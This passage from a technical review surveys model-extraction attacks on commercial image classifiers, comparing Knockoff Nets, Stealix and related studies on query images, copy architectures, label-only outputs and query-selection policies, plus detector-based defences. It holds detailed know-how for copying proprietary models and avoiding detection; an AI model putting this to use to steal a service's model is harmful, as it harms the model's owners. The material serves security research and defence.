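Medical images are a harder test because an attacker can't easily collect large numbers of them. *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, MICCAI 2024) describes an attack on a classifier that sorts ultrasound images of the gallbladder into normal, benign and malignant. The classifier was right on 90.2% of the test images and returned only labels. The attacker could send it 5,000 images.

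The query images were frames from a public collection of gallbladder ultrasound videos, so they were problem-domain images. Copies trained on randomly chosen frames reached accuracies between 62.3% and 71.3%, depending on the copy's architecture. The best copy reached 77%, a relative accuracy of 0.85. Raj and colleagues also trained this copy on frames that they had not sent to the victim, using the predictions of earlier versions of the copy as labels. They stress that it beat two radiologists, who achieved 70.0% and 68.3%, but it had learned from the labels of a victim that had already beaten both radiologists by about 20 points.

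These copies are worse than those made with the same number of CINIC-10 images, even though they were made with the right kind of images. The pool may have been too uniform. Its 15,800 frames came from only 64 videos, and neighbouring frames look much alike, so 5,000 queries probably contained far fewer distinct views. The test set was also small. All the published accuracies are multiples of 1/122, which suggests 122 test images and a margin of about 8 points on either side of each result.

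Raj and colleagues did not try everyday photographs, which they consider ill-suited because they look so different from medical images. This is plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

### Small photographs against a satellite classifier

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested dissimilar query images directly in *Stealix*. One of their victims sorted EuroSAT satellite pictures into ten kinds of land use, such as forest, highway and pasture. As a baseline for their own attack, they ran Knockoff Nets against this victim with CIFAR-10 photographs as queries. They used 500 queries per class, or 5,000 in total, and the victim returned only labels. They repeated the comparison with three other victims. One recognised the main object in PASCAL VOC photographs, another recognised ten classes from DomainNet, which mixes photographs with sketches, paintings and clip art, and the last was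 a CIFAR-10 classifier. For the CIFAR-10 victim, they used the satellite pictures as queries.

The table shows accuracy in per cent. The victims were ResNet-34 networks and the copies were ResNet-18 networks. Each copy's accuracy is an average over three runs.

| Victim | Victim's accuracy | Copy from victim's own training images | Copy from unrelated images | Copy from Stealix's generated images |
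|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 98.2 | 95.6 | 40.1 (CIFAR-10) | 65.9 |
| PASCAL VOC | 82.7 | 34.6 | 22.3 (CIFAR-10) | 40.0 |
| DomainNet | 83.9 | 74.6 | 39.3 (CIFAR-10) | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 76.7 | 24.4 (EuroSAT) | 49.6 |

When the satellite classifier was copied using CIFAR-10 photographs instead of the victim's own images, the copy's accuracy was 55 points lower. Only the images changed, so they caused the loss. Using a different network did not help, as copies built on ResNet-34 and VGG-16 also reached only about 40% accuracy. Subtracting chance lowers the relative accuracy from 0.41 to 0.34.

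This result is consistent with the first demonstrations, because Zhuang and colleagues ran the attack under much harsher conditions. Orekondy and colleagues had twelve times as many queries, probabilities instead of labels, and a pool with a thousand categories instead of ten. Correia-Silva and colleagues copied a satellite-image classifier almost perfectly, but with 3.4 million queries and only two classes.

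Pretrained weights may be another difference. Zhuang and colleagues do not state which weights their copies started from. With 5,000 original CIFAR-10 images, their copy reached 76.7%. In experiments by Oliynyk and colleagues, a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights reached about 89% with the same number of original images and label-only output. This suggests that the Stealix copies started from random weights, although the training settings also differed. If so, the copies also had to learn from the CIFAR-10 photographs what pretraining would have provided.

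Image resolution is another possible cause. CIFAR-10 images measure 32 by 32 pixels, EuroSAT images 64 by 64, and the PASCAL VOC images 256 by 256. The copy of the PASCAL VOC victim did poorly with CIFAR-10 queries, but it also did poorly with the victim's own training images, of which there were only about 73 per class. We therefore can't say how much the low resolution of the CIFAR-10 images contributed.

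### What generated images change

Stealix replaces the unrelated photographs with pictures made for the task. The attacker needs one real image of each class and uses a vision-language model, which scores how well a text matches a picture, to find a string of words that fits this image. Stable Diffusion generates ten pictures from the string, and the attacker sends them to the victim. The string's score, which Zhuang and colleagues call prompt consistency, is the share of the ten that the victim assigns to the intended class. In later rounds, pictures that the victim put in another class serve as examples of what to avoid, and a genetic algorithm recombines the images behind the best strings until the attacker has no queries left.

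Against the satellite classifier, this raised the copy's accuracy from 40.1% to 65.9% with the same number of queries. The victim's feedback contributed to the gain. When the researchers instead had another model write an ordinary description of each class from the real image and the class name, the copy reached 55.2% accuracy. For residential areas, the description was "an aerial view of a residential area", and the victim assigned only 8.8% of the resulting pictures to that class. The victim assigned 71.0% of the pictures to that class when they were generated from the string Stealix found, which made little sense to a human reader.

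The comparison with unrelated images is not entirely fair, because an attacker with a real image of every class knows what the task looks like. But the real images alone do not explain the result. In a control experiment with a different generation method, a copy trained on generated satellite pictures reached 59.0% with the victim's labels and 29.9% with the intended classes as labels.

The advantage shrank when the generator modelled the subject poorly. Zhuang and colleagues attacked a classifier that detects tumours in tissue images (91.2% accurate) and one that grades eye disease (61.7% accurate). Stable Diffusion could not draw convincing retinas. On the tissue task, 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries produced a copy with 50.0% accuracy, no better than chance. The copy made with Stealix reached 62.2%, and the copy made with the victim's own training images reached 76.3%.

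On eye disease, copying with CIFAR-10 queries reached 56.1% accuracy and Stealix reached 58.0%. The CIFAR-10 copy's relative accuracy of 0.91 is weak evidence of success, because an attack whose generated pictures were noise also reached 46.1%. Guessing would yield only 20% if the five grades were equally common. One grade probably dominates the test images, which would let a copy score well by predicting that grade most of the time.

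### Class overlap, visual domain and diversity

Unrelated images could work for three reasons. The pool may include some of the victim's classes. It may share a visual domain with the victim's images, for example if both are ordinary camera photographs with similar colours, textures and shapes. Or it may be varied enough to reach both sides of every decision boundary, as the lemon and the wasp did for the warbler. A large collection such as ImageNet often has all three properties, so the first demonstrations couldn't separate their effects.

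The attack can work even when the query images and the victim have no classes in common. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* repeated the Knockoff Nets attack with 100,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-34 for both victim and copy and giving the attacker the victim's output probabilities. One victim recognised 43 kinds of traffic sign, none of which is an ImageNet category, and the copy reached 94.8% accuracy against the victim's 98.1%. The relative accuracy was 0.97, the same as for a victim that recognised common objects, where ImageNet covers 42% of the classes. Street scenes in ImageNet probably show some traffic signs in the background, but they are unlikely to show all 43 kinds often enough to explain the result.

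The eye-disease classifier in the same experiments also shared no class with ImageNet, but its copy reached only 53.5% accuracy against the original's 71.1%, a ratio of 0.75. A difference in visual domain would explain why the traffic-sign classifier was easier to copy than the eye-disease one. Traffic signs are coloured and sharply outlined, so features learned from everyday photographs should suit them better than retinal scans, which mostly lack these qualities. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two tasks also differ in difficulty.

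Stealix offers a more controlled test of similarity. For each class, Zhuang and colleagues compared images generated from a prompt with high prompt consistency and from one with low consistency. They kept only images that the victim had assigned to the intended class, and trimmed the two sets to equal size. The high-consistency prompts gave better copies for all four victims. Higher consistency also went with a smaller distance between the generated and real images in the victim's second-to-last layer (rank correlations between −0.63 and −0.88). So images whose representations in the victim are closer to those of its own images are more useful, even when their number and labels are the same.

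Similarity to the victim's data is not enough, however. Prompting Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a" followed by the class name produced suitable pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the victim recognised them about as consistently as it did Stealix's pictures. Yet the resulting copy reached only 27.4%, slightly above the 24.4% from satellite pictures, while Stealix's copy reached 49.6%. The researchers attribute the gap to diversity. They estimated that 40% of the victim's real images fell within the range covered by the class-name pictures, compared with 76% for Stealix's. For the DomainNet victim, CIFAR-10 photographs gave a better copy (39.3%) than pictures generated from class names (31.9%), so varied real photographs can evidently work better than monotonous pictures of the right subject.

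Swapping the query images with the victim's kind of images also suggests that diversity matters. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* includes an experiment that used retinal scans as queries against the other four victims. The copies reached between 3.9% and 41.9%, whereas ImageNet queries had given between 70.9% and 94.8% for the same victims. The distance between retinal scans and everyday photographs is the same whichever serves as queries, so it can't explain why the attack did far better with photographs. The satellite experiment shows a smaller gap of the same kind. Querying with CIFAR-10 images copied the satellite classifier better than querying with satellite images copied the CIFAR-10 classifier. The number of classes and the difficulty of the tasks explain some of the asymmetry, but ImageNet's variety is the most likely explanation for the rest.

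Diversity matters partly because the copy can learn a class only if the victim sometimes predicts it. If an attacker sends 5,000 retinal scans to the bird service and the classifier labels 4,900 of them "heron", only 100 images are left for learning about sparrows and gulls. A milder version happened with ImageNet queries. The CIFAR-10 victim rarely predicted "deer" or "horse", and the copy reached 0.88 and 0.82 of the victim's accuracy on these classes, compared with at least 0.92 on the others.

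An attacker can get more variety from a fixed collection of images by blending them. Oliynyk and colleagues list an attack that blended pairs of unrelated images and copied a CIFAR-10 classifier using only its predicted labels, reaching 89.6% accuracy compared with the victim's 90.5%. They estimate that the attack took more than a million queries. Without a run on unblended images with the same number of queries, these figures do not show how much the blending helped.

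Plain noise is the extreme case, with no recognisable content and no shared visual domain. None of these studies tested noise alone as a query set, but an attack that begins with noise gives some idea of how it would perform. Zhuang and colleagues tested a method that trains an image generator from scratch while querying the victim, with 2 million queries per class. When the victim returned probabilities and accepted unrounded pixel values, the copy of the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 87.4% and the copy of the satellite classifier 19.0%. When the victim returned only labels and pixels had to be whole numbers, as in ordinary image files, the figures were 23.7% and 11.1%, the latter about the level of guessing. Thesia and Suthar (2026) argue in *DiMEx* that the noise such generators produce at the start wastes thousands of queries and is easy for the service to notice.

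### How unrelated queries look to the service

Real photographs can also give an attacker away. A bird classification service normally receives pictures of birds, so a customer who sends thousands of pictures of trucks and kitchens stands out. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* used this to build a defence in which a second classifier screens each picture before the victim model classifies it. The researchers trained the second classifier to separate the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet images, then tested it on new images of both kinds and on photographs from OpenImages.

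For birds, traffic signs, retinal scans and CIFAR-10 objects, the detector correctly classified 93% to 99% of images, both the attacker's and the legitimate ones. OpenImages queries were no harder to detect, although it had not trained on them. For the classifier of common objects, the detector did only slightly better than chance, because legitimate pictures of everyday objects look like ImageNet photographs. An attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts, because the detector judges each image separately.

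Even at a 93% detection rate, the bird service would wrongly flag seven of every hundred pictures from honest customers. The test also assumed that these customers send images like those in the victim's test set, but real customers may upload blurred or badly cropped images, or the wrong picture. A service with a narrow task can probably tolerate these errors more easily than a general one.

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* argues, without measuring it, that this defence would detect attacks no better than chance if an attacker who knows the task sent images from the problem domain instead. Oliynyk and colleagues likewise expect that a monitor strict enough to flag such images would turn away paying customers. For an attacker who can get problem-domain images, unrelated images therefore have the disadvantage of being easier to detect, besides the loss of accuracy.

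## Experiments on the copy's architecture, its pretrained weights and the victim's output

Besides the query images, the attacker chooses the copy's architecture and its initial weights. The operator of the service decides how much of the victim's output to return. Researchers have tested all three choices, though they often changed something else at the same time.

### Matching the victim's architecture

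In the main Knockoff Nets experiments, the victim and the copy had the same architecture, but Orekondy and colleagues also tried mismatched pairs. They trained one ResNet-34 and one VGG-16 victim on images of the 256 common objects, and copied each with seven architectures: AlexNet (an eight-layer network from 2012), VGG-16, DenseNet-161 and four ResNets with 18 to 101 layers.

Giving the copy the same architecture as the victim mattered little. ResNet-34 copied the VGG-16 victim about as well as it copied the ResNet-34 victim, and VGG-16 also copied both about equally well. Which architecture the copy used mattered more. AlexNet gave the worst copies of both victims, and ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 were among the best. Orekondy and colleagues concluded that an attacker gains from using a more complex network.

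The ranking of architectures by complexity follows their accuracy on ImageNet more closely than their number of weights. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, more than ResNet-101 (about 45 million) or DenseNet-161 (about 29 million). All the copies started from ImageNet weights, so the better architectures may have produced better copies because they started with better features.

### Copy size and number of queries

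Most earlier studies concluded that the copy should be at least as complex as the victim. Oliynyk and colleagues argue that the copy's size should instead suit the number and complexity of the labelled images it learns from. The victim's size is a poor guide because its developer may have picked a far larger network than the task needs.

The evidence comes from the CIFAR-10 attacks described earlier, in which the victims returned only labels. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three copies of the ResNet-34 victim, each trained from random weights. The victim itself was 93.6% accurate. The attacker queried it with randomly chosen original images. SimpleNet has about 5 million weights, about a quarter as many as ResNet-34.

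| Queries | SimpleNet copy (random starting weights) | ResNet-18 copy (ImageNet weights) | ResNet-34 copy (ImageNet weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.4 | 82.3 | 79.4 |
| 5,000 | 72.3 | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 92.0 | 91.9 |
| 20,000 | 85.2 | 93.4 | 94.7 |
| 45,000 | 90.5 | 95.3 | 96.7 |

With 1,000 queries, the smaller ResNet-18 copy beat the ResNet-34 copy, which shared the victim's architecture, by 3 points. The two were nearly equal at 5,000 and 10,000 queries, and ResNet-34 led by 1.4 points from 20,000 onwards. Oliynyk and colleagues write that ResNet-18's advantage sometimes lasted up to 20,000 queries, but at that budget it led only in fidelity and only for this victim, by 92.40% to 92.39%, a difference of one test image out of 10,000.

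The other image sources fit the same pattern. With CINIC-10 images, which Oliynyk and colleagues consider more complex than the originals, ResNet-34 was usually the better copy. With the simpler synthetic images, ResNet-18 was better at 1,000 and 5,000 queries. But the choice of images matters more to an attacker than the choice between these networks. With original images, switching networks never changed accuracy by more than 3 points, whereas replacing 45,000 original images with synthetic ones lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 copy by 16 to 22 points.

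Oliynyk and colleagues suggest checking whether an architecture suits the task by training it on the original images with their correct labels. An attacker has neither the images nor the labels, but can hold back part of the transfer set and compare candidate networks on it. Scores on this held-back part can differ greatly from the copy's accuracy on real test images.

If their rule extends to unrelated natural images, it would favour large copies, because a collection like ImageNet is large and varied. That would agree with the ranking in Knockoff Nets.

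### What the starting weights contribute

SimpleNet was the only one of the three copies that started from random weights. It trailed ResNet-18 by 32 points at 1,000 queries and by 5 points at 45,000. SimpleNet is also smaller, so the gap reflects both size and starting weights. The three victims, which learned from correct labels, help to separate these effects. Replacing SimpleNet with a ResNet-34 that started from random weights added 1.9 points of accuracy, and starting the ResNet-34 from ImageNet weights added another 3.5. Pretrained weights probably matter much more when images are scarce, because the copy then has too few examples to learn general visual features.

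With enough queries, the pretrained copies became more accurate than their victims. The ResNet-34 copy in the table reached 96.7%, compared with the victim's 93.6%, and a ResNet-34 copy of the SimpleNet victim reached 96.3%, compared with 91.8%. The copies cannot have learned this extra accuracy from the victims' labels alone, so a relative accuracy of 1.05 in such a case partly reflects what the copy had already learned from ImageNet.

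Oliynyk and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, in which attacks were much less effective without pretrained weights. That study probably overestimates the benefit of pretraining, because its pretraining data overlapped with the victim's training data.

### Victims trained from scratch

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* replicated Knockoff Nets and came close to the original relative accuracies for common objects (0.97 against 0.96) and birds (0.92 against 0.89), but not for eye disease (0.75 against 0.82). The researchers attribute this shortfall to having trained a different victim, which labelled the transfer set differently. Their victim was also far more accurate than the original, and they tested on 21,278 images instead of 1,000, so the two ratios are hard to compare.

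All these victims had started from ImageNet weights. The researchers then trained two small victims from random weights, a five-layer network for traffic signs and a nine-layer network for CIFAR-10. They attacked both in the same way, with copies that still started from ImageNet weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Victim | Victim's accuracy | ResNet-34 copy | VGG-16 copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
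| Traffic signs | ResNet-34, pretrained | 98.1 | 94.8 | 90.1 |
| Traffic signs | 5 layers, from scratch | 91.5 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, pretrained | 94.6 | 88.2 | 82.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 layers, from scratch | 84.5 | 61.4 | 64.7 |

The attack did much worse against the small victims. For traffic signs, the ResNet-34 copy reached 60% of the victim's accuracy, down from 97%. The researchers concluded that Knockoff Nets is much less effective when the victim does not build on a pretrained network.

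VGG-16 copies of the ResNet-34 victims were about 5 points worse than ResNet-34 copies, but VGG-16 copies of the small victims, which resembled neither network, were 2 to 3 points better. ResNet-34's advantage on the ResNet-34 victims therefore probably came from sharing their architecture or starting weights, not from being the stronger network in general. This conflicts mildly with Orekondy and colleagues, who saw little loss when the victim came from one of these two families and the copy from the other.

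We can't attribute the whole drop to the victims' random starting weights, because the small victims also had fewer layers, a different training procedure and lower accuracy. Input size may have differed too, because the researchers enlarged the 32-pixel images of these two datasets for the pretrained networks. If the small victims worked at 32 pixels, the ImageNet photographs were shrunk to that size and lost much of their detail.

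Oliynyk and colleagues concluded the opposite, that training a victim from scratch does not make it harder to copy. With 45,000 CINIC-10 images, their pretrained ResNet-18 copies reached about 0.955 of the accuracy of both victims trained from scratch and 0.94 of the accuracy of the pretrained victim.

The two results are compatible if the query images explain the difference. CINIC-10 images show the victim's own classes, which any competent CIFAR-10 classifier separates well. ImageNet photographs mostly don't show traffic signs, and a network trained only on traffic signs may give erratic outputs for them. A network pretrained on ImageNet already has features suited to such photographs, and its copy starts with similar ones. Random starting weights might then protect a victim against unrelated images but not against images of its own classes. No experiment here tests this directly, which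 would require attacking two victims that differ only in their starting weights with both kinds of image.

### Copies trained from scratch

Oliynyk and colleagues also tested how much it matters whether the victim and the copy start from similar weights. They copied all three victims with SimpleNet, which starts from random weights. With 45,000 synthetic images, the copies had a fidelity of 68.4% to the SimpleNet victim and 68.3% to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, but only 51.0% to the pretrained ResNet-34. They advise the attacker to follow the victim's training strategy.

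The evidence for this advice is weaker than the 17-point gap suggests. With original images, the same copies had fidelities of 90.6%, 91.4% and 90.3%, so the effect nearly vanished. With synthetic images, the pretrained ResNet-18 copies also did worst against the pretrained victim (74.0%, compared with 78.8% and 77.3% for the other two victims), although they shared its training strategy. So some of the gap must come from how this victim labelled the synthetic images. It may have labelled them too predictably. It put 96.8% of the held-back synthetic images in the class that the generator was meant to draw, so its answers added little to what the attacker already knew.

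The advice would also be poor for an attacker who can choose freely. The pretrained ResNet-18 copies had higher fidelity than the SimpleNet copies even when the victims were trained from scratch, by 9 to 10 points with 45,000 synthetic images. An attacker therefore does better with the pretrained ResNet-18 however the developer trained the victim, although part of the gain comes from its larger size rather than its pretrained weights.

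### Complete probabilities, shortened answers and labels

A service can hide part of its output by returning only the k most probable classes (top-k), by rounding the probabilities, or by returning only the label. Orekondy and colleagues tested all three on the victim that recognises 256 common objects, using ILSVRC images and up to 40,000 queries. They left the top-k probabilities unchanged and set the others to zero, so for k = 2, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) would become (0.7, 0.2, 0).

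Copies trained only on the victim's labels reached 0.76 to 0.84 of the accuracy of copies trained on its full probabilities. When the victim returned its top two classes, the figure rose to 0.91, and with the top five it rose to 0.96. Rounding the probabilities to two decimals had almost no effect (0.99), even though it turns every probability below 0.005 into zero. Most of what the copy learns from the probabilities therefore seems to lie in the few largest ones. An operator who wants to hinder copying would have to remove nearly everything except the label.

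*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* compared the two extremes, complete probabilities and labels, for five victims that had all started from ImageNet weights.

| Victim | Classes | Victim's accuracy (%) | Copy from probabilities (%) | Copy from labels (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | 256 | 74.6 | 68.5 | 41.9 | 26.6 |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2 | 54.8 | 18.0 | 36.8 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 98.1 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 0.8 |
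| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6 | 71.1 | 53.6 | 17.5 |
| Eye disease | 5 | 71.1 | 59.3 | 54.7 | 4.6 |

The researchers attribute the losses to the number of classes. With two classes, the complete output is a single free number, and the label gives the most important fact about it, whether it is above or below one half. With 200 classes, the output contains 199 free numbers, and the label shows only which class came first. Many of the 200 bird species may seldom or never come first on unrelated photographs, which leaves the copy with few or no examples of them.

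This explanation fits the two victims with the most classes, but not the other three. The researchers describe the loss for those three as low or zero, yet the CIFAR-10 copy lost 17.5 points with only ten classes, while the traffic-sign copy lost less than one point with 43. The victim's confidence may also matter. If a victim gives its top class a probability near 1 for almost every image, its complete output adds little to the label. Orekondy and colleagues noticed that their own eye-disease victim was confident about all images, which would fit the small loss for that task. High confidence could also explain the traffic-sign result, although the researchers did not report how confident that victim was.

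Comparisons in the table are reliable only within a row, because its scores for copies trained on probabilities differ, without explanation, from those in the same researchers' replication. The bird copy scored 54.8% in the table and 70.9% in the replication, and the CIFAR-10 copy scored 71.1% and 88.2%. Oliynyk and colleagues' list of earlier attacks on CIFAR-10 puts the 88.2% beside the 53.6% for the copy trained on labels. This makes the loss from using labels instead of probabilities look about twice as large as the 17.5 points in the table's like-for-like comparison.

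Because of such differences, *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, does not rank extraction methods across papers. It recommends holding the data, the copy's architecture and the way of choosing queries fixed, and reporting fidelity as a curve over the number of queries. Even the two experiments on common objects gave different results, though both used ImageNet photographs and ResNet-34 networks. Copies trained on labels reached 0.76 to 0.84 of the accuracy of copies trained on probabilities in one experiment, and 0.61 in the other.

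An attacker who gets only labels can make up for some of the loss by sending more images, as *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) notes. In one attack listed by Oliynyk and colleagues, the copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached a fidelity of 77.3% from probabilities and 64.2% from labels, using 10,000 unrelated images in each case. The attack needed about three times as many images to get a similar fidelity from labels as from probabilities, reaching 78.4% with 30,000.

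That rate varies across attacks. Another attack on the list, which uses the victim's answers to reconstruct images similar to its training data, lost only 2.4 points of fidelity at 10,000 queries when it had to use labels (75.4% instead of 77.8%). Some attacks with artificial images still lost 7 to 13 points of accuracy after millions of queries.

### Why copies miss the victim's mistakes

A more accurate victim is easier to copy faithfully. Oliynyk and colleagues showed this by splitting fidelity into two parts, the victim's correct answers and its mistakes. They used copies with the same architecture as the victim and 45,000 original images. For the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch, their percentages correspond to the following counts among the 10,000 test images:

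| Victim | Copy | Images |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 9,215 |
| right | wrong | 146 |
| wrong | right | 452 |
| wrong | wrong, same class as the victim | 135 |
| wrong | wrong, different class from the victim | 52 |

The copy gave the same answer as the victim on 9,215 of the 9,361 images the victim classified correctly (98.4%) and on 135 of the 639 images the victim misclassified (21.1%), for an overall fidelity of 93.5%.

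If a is the victim's accuracy, c the share of its correct answers that the copy reproduces and m the share of its mistakes, then

fidelity = a × c + (1 − a) × m

The copy matches the victim on a fraction c = 0.984 of the images that the victim classifies correctly and m = 0.211 of those it misclassifies. If these rates stay fixed, each additional point of victim accuracy raises fidelity by about 0.77 points. A copy that matched all of the victim's correct answers but still only 21.1% of its mistakes would reach a fidelity of 0.936 + 0.064 × 0.211, or about 95.0%.

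Fidelity can exceed the victim's accuracy, although Oliynyk and colleagues call that accuracy a limiting factor. By the formula, this happens whenever the copy reproduces more of the victim's mistakes than it misses of the victim's correct answers. It happened once in their results, where a ResNet-34 copy of the SimpleNet victim had a fidelity of 91.95% and the victim had an accuracy of 91.76%. An earlier attack on their list reached 94.1% fidelity to a victim with 93.7% accuracy.

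The copy correctly classified 452 of the 639 images that the victim got wrong. It had started from ImageNet weights and the victim had not, so the copy had better features. Copies of the other two victims had the same kind of starting weights as the victims themselves, and they reproduced a larger share of those victims' mistakes, 43.6% for SimpleNet and 51.4% for the pretrained ResNet-34. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that the shared training strategy is the reason.

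The query images may be another reason. The attacker sent images from the victim's training set, and a network usually classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so the returned labels would have contained few mistakes to learn from. The CINIC-10 results fit this explanation. For the same victim, ResNet-18 copies reproduced 30% of the mistakes with the original images and 43% with CINIC-10 images, going by the published accuracies and fidelities. However, the CINIC-10 copy was also less accurate, and a weaker copy will share more of the victim's errors on difficult images by chance.

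A copy that doesn't reproduce the victim's mistakes is better for an attacker who wants a working product, but worse for one who wants to study the victim's weaknesses. It is not known how often a copy made with unrelated images would match the victim's mistakes compared with its correct answers.

### Adversarially trained victims and large pretrained models

Some developers use adversarial training, in which a network also trains on pictures slightly altered to fool it, so that such changes no longer affect its answers. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, warn that this may make a model easier to copy, citing 2022 work by Khaled and colleagues. They explain that different attacks exploit the same internal representations, so a defence against one can weaken the defence against another. But their survey also lists defences that use other forms of robust training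 to make copying harder, so robustness does not necessarily help the attacker. None of the experiments described above on architecture, starting weights or output used an adversarially trained victim.

The evidence is just as thin for victims fine-tuned from today's large vision models, which learn from far more images than ImageNet contains. Wang and Luan argue that large general-purpose models increase the risk of copying because they accept free-form prompts and adapt to new tasks from a few examples, but a classifier that accepts only pictures and returns one of a fixed list of classes does not accept prompts. In the closest evidence available, victims that started from ImageNet weights were easy to copy when the copy also started from ImageNet weights. If the same holds for larger models, a developer who builds on a freely downloadable one also gives the attacker a good starting point,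 but a ResNet-34 is too small and old to show whether it does.

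## Experiments on choosing queries within a budget

When a service charges for each prediction, the attacker has to decide which images in the pool to pay for. The simplest method is to draw them at random, which requires no information about the images and lets the attacker send every query at once. Orekondy and colleagues point out that a random draw can waste much of the budget on images that do little to improve the copy, such as photos of dogs sent to a bird classifier.

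Sending more random queries improves the copy, but by less and less as the budget grows. In *A Framework for the Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2019) sent random ImageNet photographs to a CIFAR-10 classifier that returned only labels. The copy's fidelity was 63.8% after 10,000 queries, 71.4% after 20,000, 76.8% after 30,000 and 81.6% after 100,000. The largest budget used every image in the pool, so choosing images more carefully can only help at smaller budgets.

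Orekondy and colleagues plotted similar curves for their four victims, with budgets of up to 100,000 queries, comparing random selection with a policy that learns from the victim's answers which images to send next. The gap between the curves shows the accuracy gained at the same budget or the queries saved at the same accuracy. For the bird classifier CUBS200 and the D² pool, which contains the victim's own training images, random selection needed 60,000 queries to reach 68.3% accuracy, and the policy needed 10,000.

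### How the Knockoff Nets policy works

The policy chooses categories rather than single images, so every image in the pool needs a category label. For ILSVRC, these are its 1,000 existing labels, which need not correspond to the victim's classes. Orekondy and colleagues note that an attacker without labels could cluster the images instead.

The categories are the leaves of a tree with a single root called "entity". For ILSVRC, Orekondy and colleagues added a middle level of 30 groups. They used a pretrained network to represent each image as 2,048 numbers, averaged these over each category, and grouped categories with similar averages. For D², the middle level was the dataset each image came from. OpenImages already had a hierarchy.

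The tree lets the policy learn from few queries. The policy sends four images per step, so 60,000 queries allow 15,000 steps. That averages only 15 steps for each of the 1,000 categories, but 500 for each of the 30 groups. A good result for a picture of a goldfinch can make all the categories in its group more likely to be chosen, including birds the attacker has not yet tried.

Each branch z has a score H(z). At each fork, the policy samples branch z with probability π(z), given by a softmax over the scores at that fork.

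The starting scores make all the leaves equally likely. Once the policy reaches a leaf, it draws images from that category, sends them to the victim and computes a reward r from the answers. It then works back up the tree and adjusts the scores by the gradient-bandit rule, a standard method for learning by trial which of several options pays best. The rule compares r with a baseline r̄, the average reward over the last 25 steps:

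H(z) ← H(z) + α (r − r̄)(1 − π(z)) for the branch it took

H(z′) ← H(z′) − α (r − r̄) π(z′) for every other branch at the fork

The step size α is 1 divided by the number of times the policy has drawn that option, so later results change the scores less.

Suppose a fork has two branches, "animals" and "furniture", both with score 0 and probability 0.50. The policy chooses "animals" and receives a reward of 0.8 when the baseline is 0.5. With a step size of 1, the score of "animals" rises by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the score of "furniture" falls by the same amount. The new probability of "animals" is exp(0.15) / (exp(0.15) + exp(−0.15)), or about 0.57. If the reward had been 0.2, the probability of "animals" would have fallen to about 0.43.

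The formula printed in Knockoff Nets has a plus sign in the update for the branches not taken, where the standard rule has a minus. In the example, both scores would then rise by 0.15 and the probability would stay at 0.50. The same would happen at any fork with two branches, whatever their scores, because 1 − π(z) is exactly the probability of the other branch. At a fork with 30 equally likely branches, the error would hardly matter, since the branch taken would still gain 93% of the correct advantage. The plus sign is probably a misprint. It also appears in the preprint, along with an error in the softmax formula that the published version corrects. The policies in the experiments did learn clear preferences, but with many branches per fork they could have done so with either sign, so it is unclear from the results which one the code used.

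### Rewards for certainty, diversity and loss

Orekondy and colleagues tested three rewards. The certainty reward is the victim's highest probability minus its second highest. For an answer of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), it is 0.5. The idea is that a victim tends to be most certain about pictures like those it was trained on, so certain answers help the attacker find such pictures in the pool.

An attacker who chose pictures only by the victim's certainty might send thousands that the victim assigns to the same class. The diversity reward counters this. It adds up the amounts by which the victim's class probabilities exceed their recent averages, ignoring classes that fall below theirs. If the recent average is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), an answer of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) earns 0.1, and an answer of (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) earns 0.7.

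The loss reward is the cross-entropy between the victim's output and the copy's, so it favours images that the copy still gets wrong. Because this reward needs a copy that learns during querying, the attacker trains a provisional one and retrains it on the complete transfer set at the end. When the policy uses several rewards, it rescales each to between 0 and 1, subtracts that reward's recent average and adds the results.

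The certainty reward contradicts the usual advice in active learning, which is to query the examples the model finds hardest. Orekondy and colleagues also tried rewarding the victim's uncertainty, and it did worse. When most of the pool is unrelated to the task, an image the victim is uncertain about is often irrelevant.

### What the policy gained

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the copies that the policy produced with 60,000 queries. The change from random selection with the same pool is in brackets.

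| Victim | D² (contains the victim's images) | ILSVRC | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 82.7 (+6.1) | 76.2 (+0.8) | 74.2 (+0.6) |
| CUBS200 | 74.7 (+6.4) | 69.7 (+1.7) | 70.1 (+4.5) |
| Indoor67 | 76.3 (+8.0) | 69.9 (+3.4) | 70.2 (+0.3) |
| Diabetic5 | 48.3 (−0.6) | 44.6 (−3.1) | 47.7 (+0.7) |

With D², the policy gained 6 to 8 points on every victim except Diabetic5 by finding the victim's own training images in a pool of 2.2 million. Orekondy and colleagues tracked which categories it favoured over time for the bird classifier. During the first 2,000 steps, it favoured the 200 species from the victim's training set. At four images per step, it had chosen 8,000 images by then, more than the roughly 6,000 in that set, so it had largely used them up. It then turned to other categories. The researchers describe these as related and mention ostriches and jaguars, but the policy's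 favourites at this stage also included tennis shoes and mailboxes.

This success is little evidence of how well the policy works with unrelated images, because a real attacker's pool will seldom contain the victim's training data. The average gain across the four victims was 0.7 points with ILSVRC and 1.5 points with OpenImages. The largest gain was 4.5 points, for birds with OpenImages, where the policy reached 57% accuracy with about two thirds of the queries that random selection needed. Some of the smaller gains could be due to chance, especially on the small test sets of Indoor67 and Diabetic5.

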